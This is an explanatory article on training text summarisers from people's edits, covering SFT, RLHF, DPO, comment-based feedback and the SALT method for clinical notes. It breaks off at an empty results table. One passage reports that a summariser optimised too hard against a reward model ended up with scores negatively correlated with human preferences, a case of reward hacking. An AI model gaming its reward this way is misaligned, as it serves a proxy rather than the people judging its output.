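# Learning from human edits to machine-written summaries

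## What does it mean to train a summariser on human edits?

Training a summariser on human edits means collecting people's corrections to machine-written summaries and using them to change the model that wrote the summaries. Much of the work so far concerns medicine, where software turns recorded consultations into draft notes that a clinician checks before signing. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) gives three examples of corrections to such notes. In one, a doctor asked about further chest pain and the patient said no. The model wrote "chest pain", and the editor changed this to "Denies chest pain." In another, the patient answered yes to the same question, and the editor changed the same draft to "Confirms chest pain." In the third, the model wrote "Fish oil." and the editor added the dose the doctor had mentioned, two capsules twice a day.

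An edit pair is a draft summary and the edited summary a person turns it into. Yao and colleagues used edits by doctors and scribes (assistants who write up a doctor's notes) who were fixing notes they needed. The researchers gave them no instructions that might have made the edits tidier for research. The collection splits 215 conversations from ten physicians into about 4,200 short passages, each with a draft and an edited summary.

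### How a summariser learns

A language model writes a summary one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the source text $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step until it reaches an end marker. The probability of a whole summary $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

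$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a given target text. Each token of the target adds $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ to a loss, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. Suppose the target is "Denies chest pain." and the model gives "Denies" a probability of 0.02 as the first word. That word adds 3.9 to the loss, but only 0.7 once its probability has risen to 0.5. The loss is calculated the same way for every word, which is a weakness. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms.

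People can also judge summaries instead of writing them. A preference label records which of two outputs for the same source is better. A scalar score rates the quality of a whole output with a single number. The score can come from a person or from a reward model, which is a second model that learns from human judgements to produce such scores. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs by adding a layer to a trained summariser so that it outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a summary $y$ of a source $x$. They trained it on pairs in which a person had preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, with the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as the preferred summary's reward increases relative to the other's. This loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring one text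 to another depends only on the difference between their rewards.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the summariser writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the summariser's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The reward model gives one score for the complete summary, although the summariser makes a separate choice at every token. The reward also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

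The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the practical objection to all this: a good reward model is hard to train, and a bad one can spoil the result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on preference labels without one. The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, reward minus the drift penalty, whose best possible policy (the field's word for a model seen as a chooser of outputs) has a known form:

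$$\log \pi_r(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)]$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible summary of $x$, far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both summaries in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Write $\Delta(x,y)$ for $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a summary. What remains is a loss on the summariser itself, here for one labelled pair:

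$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(x,y_w) - \Delta(x,y_l)]\big)$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over all the labelled pairs. The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the source text, $y_w$ the preferred summary and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\Delta(x,y)$ is positive when the model in training gives $y$ a higher probability than the reference model does.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT.
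- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as before.

If the two models are identical at the start, both values of $\Delta$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model in training raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen model. To use DPO on an edit pair, one takes the edited summary as $y_w$ and the draft as $y_l$.

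### The loop of drafting, editing and updating

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) formalises the setting. Given a context $x$, the model produces a response $y$, which the user edits into $y'$. The paper treats the user as an unknown probability distribution $q(y' \mid x, y)$, so the edit depends on both the context and the draft. If the user changes nothing, the data still includes the result as an "empty edit", $y' = y$. The system stores the triples $(x, y, y')$ and trains the model on them, and the updated model writes the next drafts.

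Systems differ in how soon they update after an edit. *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (2019), a study of machine translation, updates its system after every corrected sentence, before translating the next. Misra and colleagues instead train in bulk on stored logs and then allow lighter adaptation during live use, because they reason that there may be too few live sessions for full fine-tuning.

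The same triple can supply a target text, a preference label or a penalty based on the amount of editing. It is an unusual preference label because a person made one text by editing the model's other text, whereas in ordinary RLHF data the model typically generates both summaries independently and a hired annotator picks between them. The person editing also had a stake in the result, so Misra and colleagues assume that the edits are of reasonable quality. That seems fair, but Yao and colleagues concede that one cannot tell from the pair alone whether the user was fixing an error or following a personal taste.

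### Edits and summaries written from scratch

Most summarisation datasets contain reference summaries, which people wrote from the source without seeing a draft. A reference and a draft can both be right even if they share almost no words. An editor usually leaves acceptable wording alone, so an edit is better evidence that someone objected to the draft's wording than a difference between the draft and a reference is.

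In clinical data, Yao and colleagues report that an average of 6.17% of tokens changed between drafts and the summaries that users had edited, compared with 45.59% between drafts and independently written references. The two figures come from different sets of conversations, which also differed in length and transcription method, so the gap does not isolate the effect of editing.

A cleaner comparison comes from machine translation. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) took 100 Arabic sentences that two systems had translated into English. The output needed 49.6 edits per 100 reference words to match the closest of four independent references. It needed 33.5, about a third fewer, to match versions that annotators had made for the purpose, mostly by correcting the output itself. The annotators had been coached to make few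 edits. Snover and colleagues expected the count to rise without that incentive, because people would do whatever took the least effort, such as pasting in an existing reference. A busy clinician correcting a summary gets no such coaching, so the amount of editing partly reflects the editor as well as the summary.

Real edits are scarce, so researchers often treat a reference as if it were an edit of the model's output. *Learning from Post-Editing* (Denkowski, Dyer and Lavie, 2014) did this for translation, and describes it as equivalent to having an editor who rewrites every output until it matches the reference, whereas a real editor would stop once the sentence was correct. Yao and colleagues call the summarisation version an imitation edit. Results on imitation edits are therefore results about references, and they apply to real corrections only as far as references resemble them.

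### Counting edits, and what closeness leaves out

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Yao and colleagues use an invented pair to illustrate how texts line up: the draft "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". Word by word, one shortest route is this:

| Draft | Edited summary | Operation |
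|---|---|---|
| patient | patient | keep |
| takes | doesn't | substitute |
| one | want | substitute |
| – | to | insert |
| – | take | insert |
| aspirin | aspirin | keep |
| daily | – | delete |

That makes five operations, which is the minimum. Dividing by the draft's five words gives a distance of 1.0, even though two of those words remain after the edit. Another sequence of five operations substitutes all four words after "patient" and then inserts "aspirin" at the end. Both sequences give the same distance but differ in which words they count as kept, so a method that trains on individual changed words, as that of Yao and colleagues does, has to use one alignment.

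Conventions differ between papers. Snover and colleagues divide the number of edits by the length of the reference, which would give 5/6 here, or about 0.83, and they count moving a block of words as one edit. Misra and colleagues count edits to pieces of words. The distance is called an edit cost when they use it to penalise the model for its draft. Raw values from different studies are comparable only if the units match.

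None of these counts measures importance. Inserting one word turns "chest pain" into "Denies chest pain", so the patient is recorded as not having the symptom. Snover and colleagues describe a translated sentence that is fluent and lacks only the word "American". It still needs four edits to match a 13-word reference, a rate of 31%, mostly because it has "the Saudis" instead of "Saudi Arabia" and puts "this week" in a different position.

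Two other measures recur in this literature. ROUGE, introduced in Lin's *ROUGE* (2004), counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that a machine summary shares with human-written summaries. A medical-concept F1 score compares the medical terms extracted from the machine summary with those extracted from a reference summary. It combines the share of the machine summary's terms that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's terms that appear in the machine summary.

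ROUGE and concept overlap both measure closeness to a reference, so a false summary can score well. If the reference is "Denies chest pain" and a model writes "Confirms chest pain", two of the three words match, giving a single-word ROUGE F1 of 0.67. A concept extractor that picks out only "chest pain" from each text would give a perfect 1.0. The reference can also be flawed. Evaluations of clinical note-writing usually treat the clinician's note as complete, as *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) observes, but such notes are often terse shorthand, so including a true detail that the doctor left out lowers the model's score. The note may also contain things the model had no way of knowing. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on edits that another model had simulated from clinicians' summaries. The output moved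 closer to the clinicians' text on several measures, but it also contained more material that the source text given to the model did not support.

### Where the idea came from

Translation researchers were counting keystrokes in corrected machine output by 1994, according to Snover and colleagues, who also cite a use of post-editing to evaluate summaries in 2002. Translation systems later began to learn from corrections. Denkowski and colleagues updated statistical systems after each sentence in 2014, and *Online Learning for Neural Machine Translation Post-editing* (2017) did the same for neural ones. Summarisation researchers first worked with human judgements instead. In 2019 Böhm and colleagues learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, and Ziegler and colleagues trained language models on human feedback across several tasks, including summarisation. In 2020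 Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons and trained models whose summaries labellers preferred to the human-written references. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (2022), Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues had 72 people either correct machine summaries or write their own. They found that a draft helped people who lacked knowledge of the subject, but did not help when it contained inaccurate information. Their experiment studied the editors, and a year later Yao and colleagues used clinicians' corrections to train the summariser.

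## What does an edit convey that a score, a ranking or a comment does not?

Suppose a patient takes 600 mg of gemfibrozil, a drug that lowers blood fats, twice a day, and a draft note gives the dose as 60 mg but is otherwise correct. Someone who notices the error could score the note 3 out of 5, rank another summary of the same consultation above it, write "the dose is wrong", or change 60 to 600.

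A developer who receives only the score knows that the note is mediocre but not why, since a correct but badly worded note might also get a 3. A preference label is not much more specific. The chosen summary may give the right dose, but it may also be shorter or better organised, and the label does not record which difference led to the choice. Labellers may even prefer the less accurate summary. Stiennon and colleagues give an example, picked to show the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, with two summaries of a post by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary claimed that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she never explicitly said. The other was accurate but missed most of her situation. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

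The comment points to the dose, but a model that learns from it still has to find the right figure in the transcript. The edit shows where to change the note and supplies the figure. It also leaves the rest of the note unchanged, which suggests that the rest was acceptable, but this is weak evidence because editors overlook errors.

| Feedback | Locates the error? | Supplies the right answer? | Shows how much the error matters? |
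|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 3 out of 5 | No | No | Partly, mixed with every other fault |
| Preference for another summary | No | Only if the other summary has it, and then unmarked | Partly, relative to the other summary's faults |
| "The dose is wrong" | Yes | No | Only if the writer adds it |
| 60 changed to 600 | Yes | Yes | No |

The edit does worst in the last column, because its size doesn't show how serious the error was. Correcting a dose from 60 to 600 is one substitution, the same edit distance as changing "takes" to "uses". A careful rater might give a summary with that tenfold underdose a score of 1 instead of 3. Labellers who compare summaries can also indicate the degree of their preference, as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers did on a nine-point confidence scale.

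An edit also doesn't show why it was made. A doctor who changes the dose in a draft may be correcting an error, or she may have decided on a new dose after the visit. Yao and colleagues suggest that corrections of errors should improve the model for everyone, whereas changes of taste suit a model personalised to one user. The doctor could explain her change in a comment if she were asked for one.

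A choice between two summaries carries at most one bit of information, and a score from 1 to 5 carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. Replacing one word of a 20-word note with a word from a vocabulary of 50,000 picks out one of a million possibilities, which is at most about 20 bits. This comparison overstates the advantage of edits, since swapping synonyms uses as many bits as correcting a dose. Still, a developer can turn an edit pair into a preference label or a score, but can't recover a corrected dose, such as "600", from a score of 3.

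### What preference labels achieve in bulk

Enough labels can train a good summariser even if each one carries little information. The standard demonstration is the 2020 work of Stiennon and colleagues, who used Reddit posts and asked for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens.

Before reading the post, the labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, because this exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. They then read the post and chose between the summaries. The researchers sent out comparisons in large batches, ran RLHF on all the labels collected so far, and included summaries from the improved models in later batches. Most of the 64,832 comparisons had only one labeller, because the researchers wanted as many comparisons as possible. Where enough labels overlapped to take the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with the researchers'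 own choices rose from 72% to 77%.

The people who wrote the posts also wrote the reference summaries. A model with 1.3 billion parameters beat these summaries 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size, trained only by supervised fine-tuning on the references, beat them 43% of the time. A model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 65% of the time after a correction for length. Without the correction, its win rate was about five points higher, because it wrote longer summaries and labellers tended to like them.

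Stiennon and colleagues' reward models became sensitive to single words, although no label had marked individual words. The researchers had labellers improve some summaries with minimal edits. Other people, who were not told which version was edited, preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model preferred it 82.8% of the time. (An appendix gives 85.6% and 83.7%.) Changing "I don't like her" to "I still like her" raised the reward by 0.64. Changing "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone", in a story about a smashed phone, lowered it by 0.64. The larger model was also biased towards longer summaries. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

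Tens of thousands of whole-summary comparisons can therefore teach a model much of what an edit shows directly. In the same test, a second person who did not know which version had been edited preferred the edited version about five times in six. Labellers agreed with each other on 72% of ordinary comparisons, so an edit pair looks like a fairly clean preference label, at least when researchers have asked the editor for an improvement. Stiennon and colleagues suggested that labellers' edits could provide a training signal, but left the idea to future work.

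Unlike a corrected text, a reward model can give rising scores to summaries that people like less and less. This happened when the researchers optimised a summariser too hard against an early version of their reward model. By the end, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### Comments that a model turns into text

A person who comments on a summary says what is wrong with it and leaves the rewriting to a model. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) introduces a training method based on such comments, called imitation learning from language feedback. For each of 5,000 training posts, again from Reddit, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions wrote three summaries. An annotator compared two of them, commented on the most important shortcoming of the third, and wrote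 an ideal summary of their own. Of the comments, 77% were about missing information and 16% about accuracy.

The method has four steps:

1. A person writes a comment $f$ on a draft $y$ of a post $x$.
2. The model receives $x$, $y$ and $f$ and writes five refinements, $z_1$ to $z_5$.
3. The researchers ask the model whether each refinement incorporates the comment. Its score is $p(\text{Yes})/[p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})]$, averaged over five wordings of the question. The refinement with the highest score becomes $z^*$.
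4. SFT trains a summariser to write $z^*$ from the post alone.

By the fourth step, the comment is gone and only a target text remains. This text serves the same purpose as an edited summary, but a model wrote it at a person's direction.

When a model revised drafts using written comments, evaluators found that the selected refinement addressed the comment's main point 57.4% of the time. Refinements made without a comment addressed the same point 30.8% of the time, and summaries the annotators wrote from scratch did so 74.0% of the time. The method for selecting a refinement was also weak. Its choice beat a random refinement 56.0% of the time, while the longest refinement would have won 65.0% of the time. A person who edits the draft directly avoids these losses. However, the refining model belongs to the GPT-3 generation, and a current model would presumably follow comments more reliably.

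Scheurer and colleagues compared training methods by asking evaluators to rank the models' summaries against the annotators' ideal ones. All the methods used 5,000 training examples, and each figure has a standard error of just under two points.

| Training signal | Wins against human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| Human-written summaries, by SFT | 35.4% |
| Comments, by SFT on refinements | 36.0% |
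| Preference labels, with a reward model picking the best of 64 summaries | 45.1% |
| Comments and preference labels together | 50.8% |

The comparison in which preference labels easily beat comments was uneven. The model trained on refinements wrote one summary per post, while in the preference condition the instruction-following model wrote 64 and the reward model picked one. Scheurer and colleagues used this method as a simpler stand-in for reinforcement learning, and it takes far more computation each time someone wants a summary. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, because the same reward model chose among 64 candidates in both and only the model that wrote them differed. Training that model on refinements added 5.7 points. Some of the gain may come from a difference in starting models, because OpenAI did not allow outside fine-tuning of the instruction-following version. Even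 so, the gain suggests that the comments contained something the preference labels lacked.

Scheurer and colleagues also report that refinements beat human-written summaries as SFT targets, but the evidence is weak. The scores were 36.0% against 35.4%, and 31.3% against 28.9% in a separate evaluation, where the gap is about one standard error. Even a tie would be interesting, because evaluators preferred the human-written summaries to the drafts 83.2% of the time, but preferred the selected refinements to the drafts only 69.1% of the time. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that refinements are easier for a model to imitate, and GPT-3 did assign them a higher probability than the human-written summaries. If that is right, edited drafts should also be better targets than human-written summaries, though nobody in this study edited a draft.

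How useful a comment is depends on who writes it. The team's earlier paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), claimed roughly human-level summaries from 100 comments. In the larger study, supervised finetuning on 100 refinements did no better than finetuning on 100 unimproved drafts. Both models won 19.6% of comparisons, fewer than the instruction-following model won with no further training. Scheurer and colleagues list several possible causes of the discrepancy, including weaker human summaries and a smaller test set in the earlier work. They also note that the researchers wrote the original 100 comments themselves, under instructions to state how the summary should improve. Hired annotators wrote the more varied comments in the larger study. For the gemfibrozil note, a comment that follows those instructions would be "the dose should be 600 mg", which is more helpful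 than "the dose is wrong" and is nearly an edit already.

### Does a comment add anything to the corrected text?

Comparing edits with comments requires both from the same people on the same drafts. Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) collected both in a dataset called DeFacto, described in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*. A model called PEGASUS wrote the drafts, which were one-sentence summaries of news articles. Crowd workers decided whether the article supported everything in the draft, explained their verdict and picked a sentence from the article as evidence. If they found an error, they also wrote an instruction for correcting it, using templates such as "remove" and "replace", and then edited the draft with as few changes as possible.

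One draft, for instance, said the BBC had denied faking a scene in *Planet Earth II*, but the article never named the programme. The worker explained the error, wrote an instruction to remove the name, and then removed it from the draft. The workers found errors in 1,821 of the dataset's 2,561 drafts.

The edits moved the drafts away from the dataset's reference summaries, lowering single-word ROUGE against the references from 48.0 to 40.3. An automatic measure of how well the article supports a summary rose from 0.69 to 0.90, while the references scored only 0.62. Many references contain claims that the article does not support, so closeness to them would again have been a misleading measure.

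Liu and colleagues then trained models to correct drafts. In one of two experiments on the comments, the model received a human comment along with each article and draft. Without comments, the largest model's output was barely closer to the human edit than the uncorrected draft was (a ROUGE score of 77.0 against 76.0). The score rose to 81.8 when the comment was an explanation and to 88.7 when it was an instruction. An instruction evidently contains most of what is in the edit, but a person has to read every new summary to write one.

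The other experiment tests more directly whether comments are useful for training. The models received only the article and the draft, and learned to write both a comment and the edited summary. If comments add useful information to the edited summaries, these models should correct drafts better than models trained on the edited summaries alone. The table gives the automatic support scores, where higher is better.

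| Model | Edited summary only | Instruction and edited summary | Explanation and edited summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0pp (11 billion parameters) | 0.835 | 0.804 | 0.867 |
| T0-3B (3 billion) | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.838 |
| T5-3B (3 billion) | 0.784 | 0.804 | 0.796 |

Learning to write explanations helped all three models a little, while learning to write instructions made two of them worse. A second automatic measure shows the same pattern, but both kinds of comment brought the output about one ROUGE point closer to the human edits. Explanations may have helped more because they supply the reason that an edit leaves out, while instructions mostly repeat the edit in other words.

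The gains are small, though, and a similar attempt by Scheurer and colleagues made performance worse. Their model that learned to write a comment on a draft and then a refinement won only 26.1% of comparisons with human summaries, while the model that learned the refinements alone won 36.0%. They suspect that the cause was the model, the amount of data or the training settings.

The DeFacto comments were also flawed. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) set out to reuse the explanations, but found that many were vague, incomplete or combined several errors, and that the workers had missed numerous errors. Better explanations might have helped the models more, but people who have to explain their edits will often do it poorly.

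### What each kind of feedback costs

In Scheurer and colleagues' study, annotators took an average of 61.5 seconds to compare summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a comment and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. Writing a comment took only 13 seconds less than writing the whole summary. The same person did all three tasks for each post, so the later tasks may have gone faster because they had already done the reading.

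The same number of examples can therefore take very different amounts of work. At these speeds, 5,000 comparisons take about 85 hours and 5,000 comments about 250, so someone with time for 5,000 comments could collect almost 15,000 comparisons instead. The extra comparisons might not change the result much, since doubling their number raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 points in Stiennon and colleagues' data. Stiennon and colleagues also could not compare their method with an SFT baseline that took equal labor, because their labels took thousands of hours and they thought it too expensive to spend as long again on high-quality human summaries.

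Neither team timed editing, but the DeFacto workers were paid $1.20 to $2.00 per summary at a rate of $12 an hour. That implies six to ten minutes for judging, explaining, finding evidence, writing the instruction and editing together. The typing is probably the quickest part. Changing 60 to 600 takes a few seconds once the reader has checked the dose against the source. A commenter has to do the same checking, but a rater can skip it and still produce a score.

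Agreement between annotators also matters, because more labels are needed when they are noisy. On whether a draft contained any factual error, the DeFacto workers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With the same correction for chance, the 72% agreement on preferences in the work of Stiennon and colleagues comes to about 0.44, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The DeFacto workers' alpha was only 0.19 for errors that came from misreading the article rather than inventing something.

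Liu and colleagues also measured how similar the workers' texts were when three people handled the same draft. Explanations had a ROUGE score of 30.5 with each other, instructions 51.0 and edited summaries 71.8. The overlap between edited summaries could come almost entirely from words that nobody changed, because they all began as the same draft, and across the dataset an edited summary scores 75.8 against its own draft. The scores therefore don't show that people agree most about edits. One person might delete an unsupported name while another replaces it with the right one, so an edit gives one acceptable answer and there may be others.

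Yao and colleagues argue that edits made in the course of ordinary work are a cheaper source of feedback than feedback commissioned for research, especially when only experts can judge the text. A doctor has to correct a machine-written note anyway, but ranking summaries for a research team takes extra time that she may not be willing to give. Their argument is based on how clinicians work, not on measured hours or prices.

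Using edits plausibly saves the expense of commissioning each additional label. The saving was modest in the study, which trained on 1,279 edited passages from seven physicians. If ranking a pair of passages took a physician as long as it took the Reddit annotators, 1,279 comparisons would take about 22 hours, or three hours per physician. The saving grows with the number of users, since a product in daily use keeps producing edits, while each new batch of commissioned labels costs as much as the last.

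Edits from ordinary work also have drawbacks that a price per label does not reflect. Yao and colleagues could collect theirs only because their company already had doctors recording consultations in its app. The software did not log keystrokes, so they had to reconstruct the changes by aligning each draft with its edited summary. Privacy rules kept them from showing the edited notes to human evaluators, so they relied on automatic measures and GPT-4 rankings for that part of the data. Their paper recommends edits as the inexpensive option, but it also refers to "expensive human-edit data" and proposes imitation edits to reduce the need for it. Both descriptions can be true, because a company with a working product gets its next edit for almost nothing, while a researcher without one has to pay people to read sources and correct drafts, at prices closer to those of DeFacto.

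## How can a model be trained on exactly the words that were changed?

The simplest way to train on an edit pair is to discard the draft and run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the edited summary. In the clinical notes that Yao and colleagues collected, editors left about 94% of tokens unchanged, so most of the SFT loss comes from words that were already in the model's draft. SFT also ignores the words that the editor removed. If a doctor changes 60 mg to 600 mg, SFT raises the probability of "600". This lowers the total probability of the alternatives, but the loss has no term that specifically penalizes "60".

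Yao and colleagues' method, Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training (SALT), uses both the machine-written summary and the edited version. It is meant to make the model less likely to produce words that the editor deleted or replaced, and more likely to produce words that the editor kept or added.

### Marking the changed words

To find the changes, the researchers aligned each draft with its edited summary using the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which its inventors published in 1970 for comparing proteins. The algorithm gives each possible alignment of two sequences a score, with a reward for every matching pair and a penalty for every mismatch or gap. It finds the best alignment by filling in a table:

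$$F(i,j) = \max\{F(i-1,j-1)+s(a_i,b_j),\;\; F(i-1,j)-g,\;\; F(i,j-1)-g\}$$

$F(i,j)$ is the best score for aligning the first $i$ tokens of the draft with the first $j$ tokens of the edited summary. The first option pairs draft token $a_i$ with edited token $b_j$, and $s$ is positive if they match and negative if they don't. The second option treats $a_i$ as deleted and the third treats $b_j$ as inserted, each with a penalty of $g$. The last cell of the table holds the best total score, and tracing the choices back from there gives the alignment.

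Yao and colleagues print the alignment below for the aspirin example, with changed words marked 1 and unchanged words marked 0.

| Draft | Edited summary | Operation | Mark in draft | Mark in edited summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | patient | keep | 0 | 0 |
| – | doesn't | insert | | 1 |
| – | want | insert | | 1 |
| – | to | insert | | 1 |
| takes | take | substitute | 1 | 1 |
| one | – | delete | 1 | |
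| aspirin | aspirin | keep | 0 | 0 |
| daily | – | delete | 1 | |

The draft's marks are therefore 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and the edited summary's are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. This alignment takes six operations, one more than the minimum, but a five-operation alignment that also keeps "patient" and "aspirin" gives the same marks. The five-operation alignment that substitutes every word after "patient" would instead mark the draft's "aspirin" as removed, and training would penalise a word the editor kept. The reward for matching pairs makes the algorithm less likely to choose that alignment.

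Yao and colleagues warn that the algorithm is more likely to reward or penalise the wrong tokens when an editor rewrites a passage heavily. Recording the changes as the user types would avoid having to guess which words changed, but they expect it to add a lot of engineering work to the product. They also suggest aligning only the medical terms, so that training concentrates on the words that matter most.

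### Raising some probabilities and lowering others

SALT gives each token one of two losses. Let $p$ be the probability that the model assigns to a token, given the source and the tokens before it in the same text. Tokens that should become more likely get the SFT loss, $-\log p$. Tokens that should become less likely get the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to discourage text that a model was producing too readily.

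| Probability of the token | Likelihood loss, $-\log p$ | Unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

A token with probability 0.6 adds 0.51 to the loss if the editor kept it and 0.92 if the editor removed it. Training can reduce the loss by raising the probability of kept tokens and lowering the probability of removed ones.

Going by the stated aims, the intended objective for one edit pair is:

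$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\sum_{\text{removed}} -\log(1-p_t) + \sum_{\text{kept}} -\log p_t}_{\text{draft}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{kept}} -\log p_t + \sum_{\text{added}} -\log p_t}_{\text{edited summary}}$$

Each of the four sums can have its own weight. With equal weights, the part for the edited summary is ordinary SFT, so SALT adds only the part for the draft. Suppose the model gives every word in the aspirin example a probability of 0.6. The draft's three removed words each add 0.92 to the loss and its two kept words each add 0.51, for a total of 3.77. The six words of the edited summary add 3.06.

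Words the editor kept appear in both parts because their contexts differ. In the draft, "aspirin" follows "patient takes one", and in the edited summary it follows "patient doesn't want to take". The penalties also depend on context, so training makes "takes" less likely after "patient" in a summary of this conversation, and affects summaries of other conversations only as far as the model generalises.

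### The printed formulas contradict the aims

Anyone who implemented SALT from the paper's equations would get a different training method. The printed formula for the edited summary applies the unlikelihood loss to the changed tokens, which are the words the editor added. Training would therefore make "Denies" less likely in a note where a doctor had inserted it. The formula for imitation edits has the same problem.

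The experiments suggest that the printed formula contains a misprint. Yao and colleagues describe their baseline as likelihood training on the whole edited summary. They also report that giving the added words more weight made the model produce more of them, but under the formula as printed it should have produced fewer.

A second problem in the appendix is that it gives removed words a weight of −1. Multiplying the unlikelihood loss by −1 turns it into $\log(1-p)$, which falls from −0.92 at a probability of 0.6 to −2.30 at 0.9. Training minimises the loss, so it would push the model towards the words the editor deleted. In the experiments the model produced fewer of those words, so the researchers must have used a different formula from the one in the appendix.

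The minus sign could simply indicate a penalty, or it could mean that the software multiplied the ordinary likelihood loss by −1, giving $\log p$. Both versions lower the probability of a removed word, but they act differently on the raw scores that a language model converts into token probabilities. The unlikelihood loss pushes a token's raw score down with a force of $p$, which shrinks as the token becomes less likely. The negated likelihood loss, which has no minimum, pushes with a force of $1-p$, which grows as the token becomes less likely. At a probability of 0.01, the force is 0.01 for the unlikelihood loss and 0.99 for the negated likelihood loss.

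The appendix also lists special weights for removed words in two variants that, according to the main text, don't train on drafts. Yao and colleagues have released their code, and anyone reimplementing SALT should take the signs from the code.

### Edits that only add words

Even the intended objective has a weakness when the editor only adds words. An editor who changed "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain." removed nothing, so SALT penalises no words. It marks both words of the draft as kept and raises their probability, including the probability that "chest" is the first word of the summary. Training on the edited summary also raises the probability of "Denies" in the same position. With equal weights, the sum $-\log p(\text{chest}) - \log p(\text{Denies})$ is smallest when each word has a probability of 0.5. SFT on the edited summary alone would keep raising the probability of "Denies"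 towards 1.

For this edit, SALT corrects the model less firmly than SFT does. The same happens with "Fish oil.", where training on the draft pushes the model to end the entry after "oil" and training on the edited summary pushes it to go on to the dose. All three sample edits that Yao and colleagues print only add words. How much this matters in practice depends on how often editors add words without removing any. Setting the weight on the draft's kept words to zero would remove the conflict while still penalizing removed words.

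### Results on notes that physicians edited

Speech recognition transcribed the clinicians' recorded consultations, a classifier sorted the utterances into the sections of a standard medical note, and a summariser wrote an entry for each group of utterances. Most entries were short. Medication entries averaged 3.8 words, and assessments, the longest, averaged 34.

The summariser was T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters. Yao and colleagues had already trained it on 52,000 consultations from a collection of 63,000, each with a human-made transcript and an independently written reference summary. The doctors and scribes corrected this model's drafts. For training on the edits, the researchers used 70 of the 215 edited notes, ten from each of seven physicians, which gave 1,279 triplets of conversation passage, draft and edited summary. The other 145 notes gave 1,457 triplets for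 evaluation and 1,458 for testing.

Further training on a small, different dataset can damage what a model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Unlike the older data, the edited notes came with transcripts produced by speech recognition, and the consultations averaged 20 minutes instead of nine. The researchers therefore tested every model on both kinds of data. They also tried replay, mixing one older example into the new training data for every two edited passages.

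The experiments used two kinds of replay. Ordinary replay applies SFT to the older reference summaries. SALT replay has the original model write drafts for the older conversations, then treats the references as imitation edits of those drafts. The table gives single-word ROUGE (ROUGE-1) and medical-concept F1, with 95% confidence intervals from five random samples of the training data.

| Training of T5-small | ROUGE-1, edited notes | ROUGE-1, older data | Concept F1, edited notes | Concept F1, older data |
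|---|---|---|---|---|
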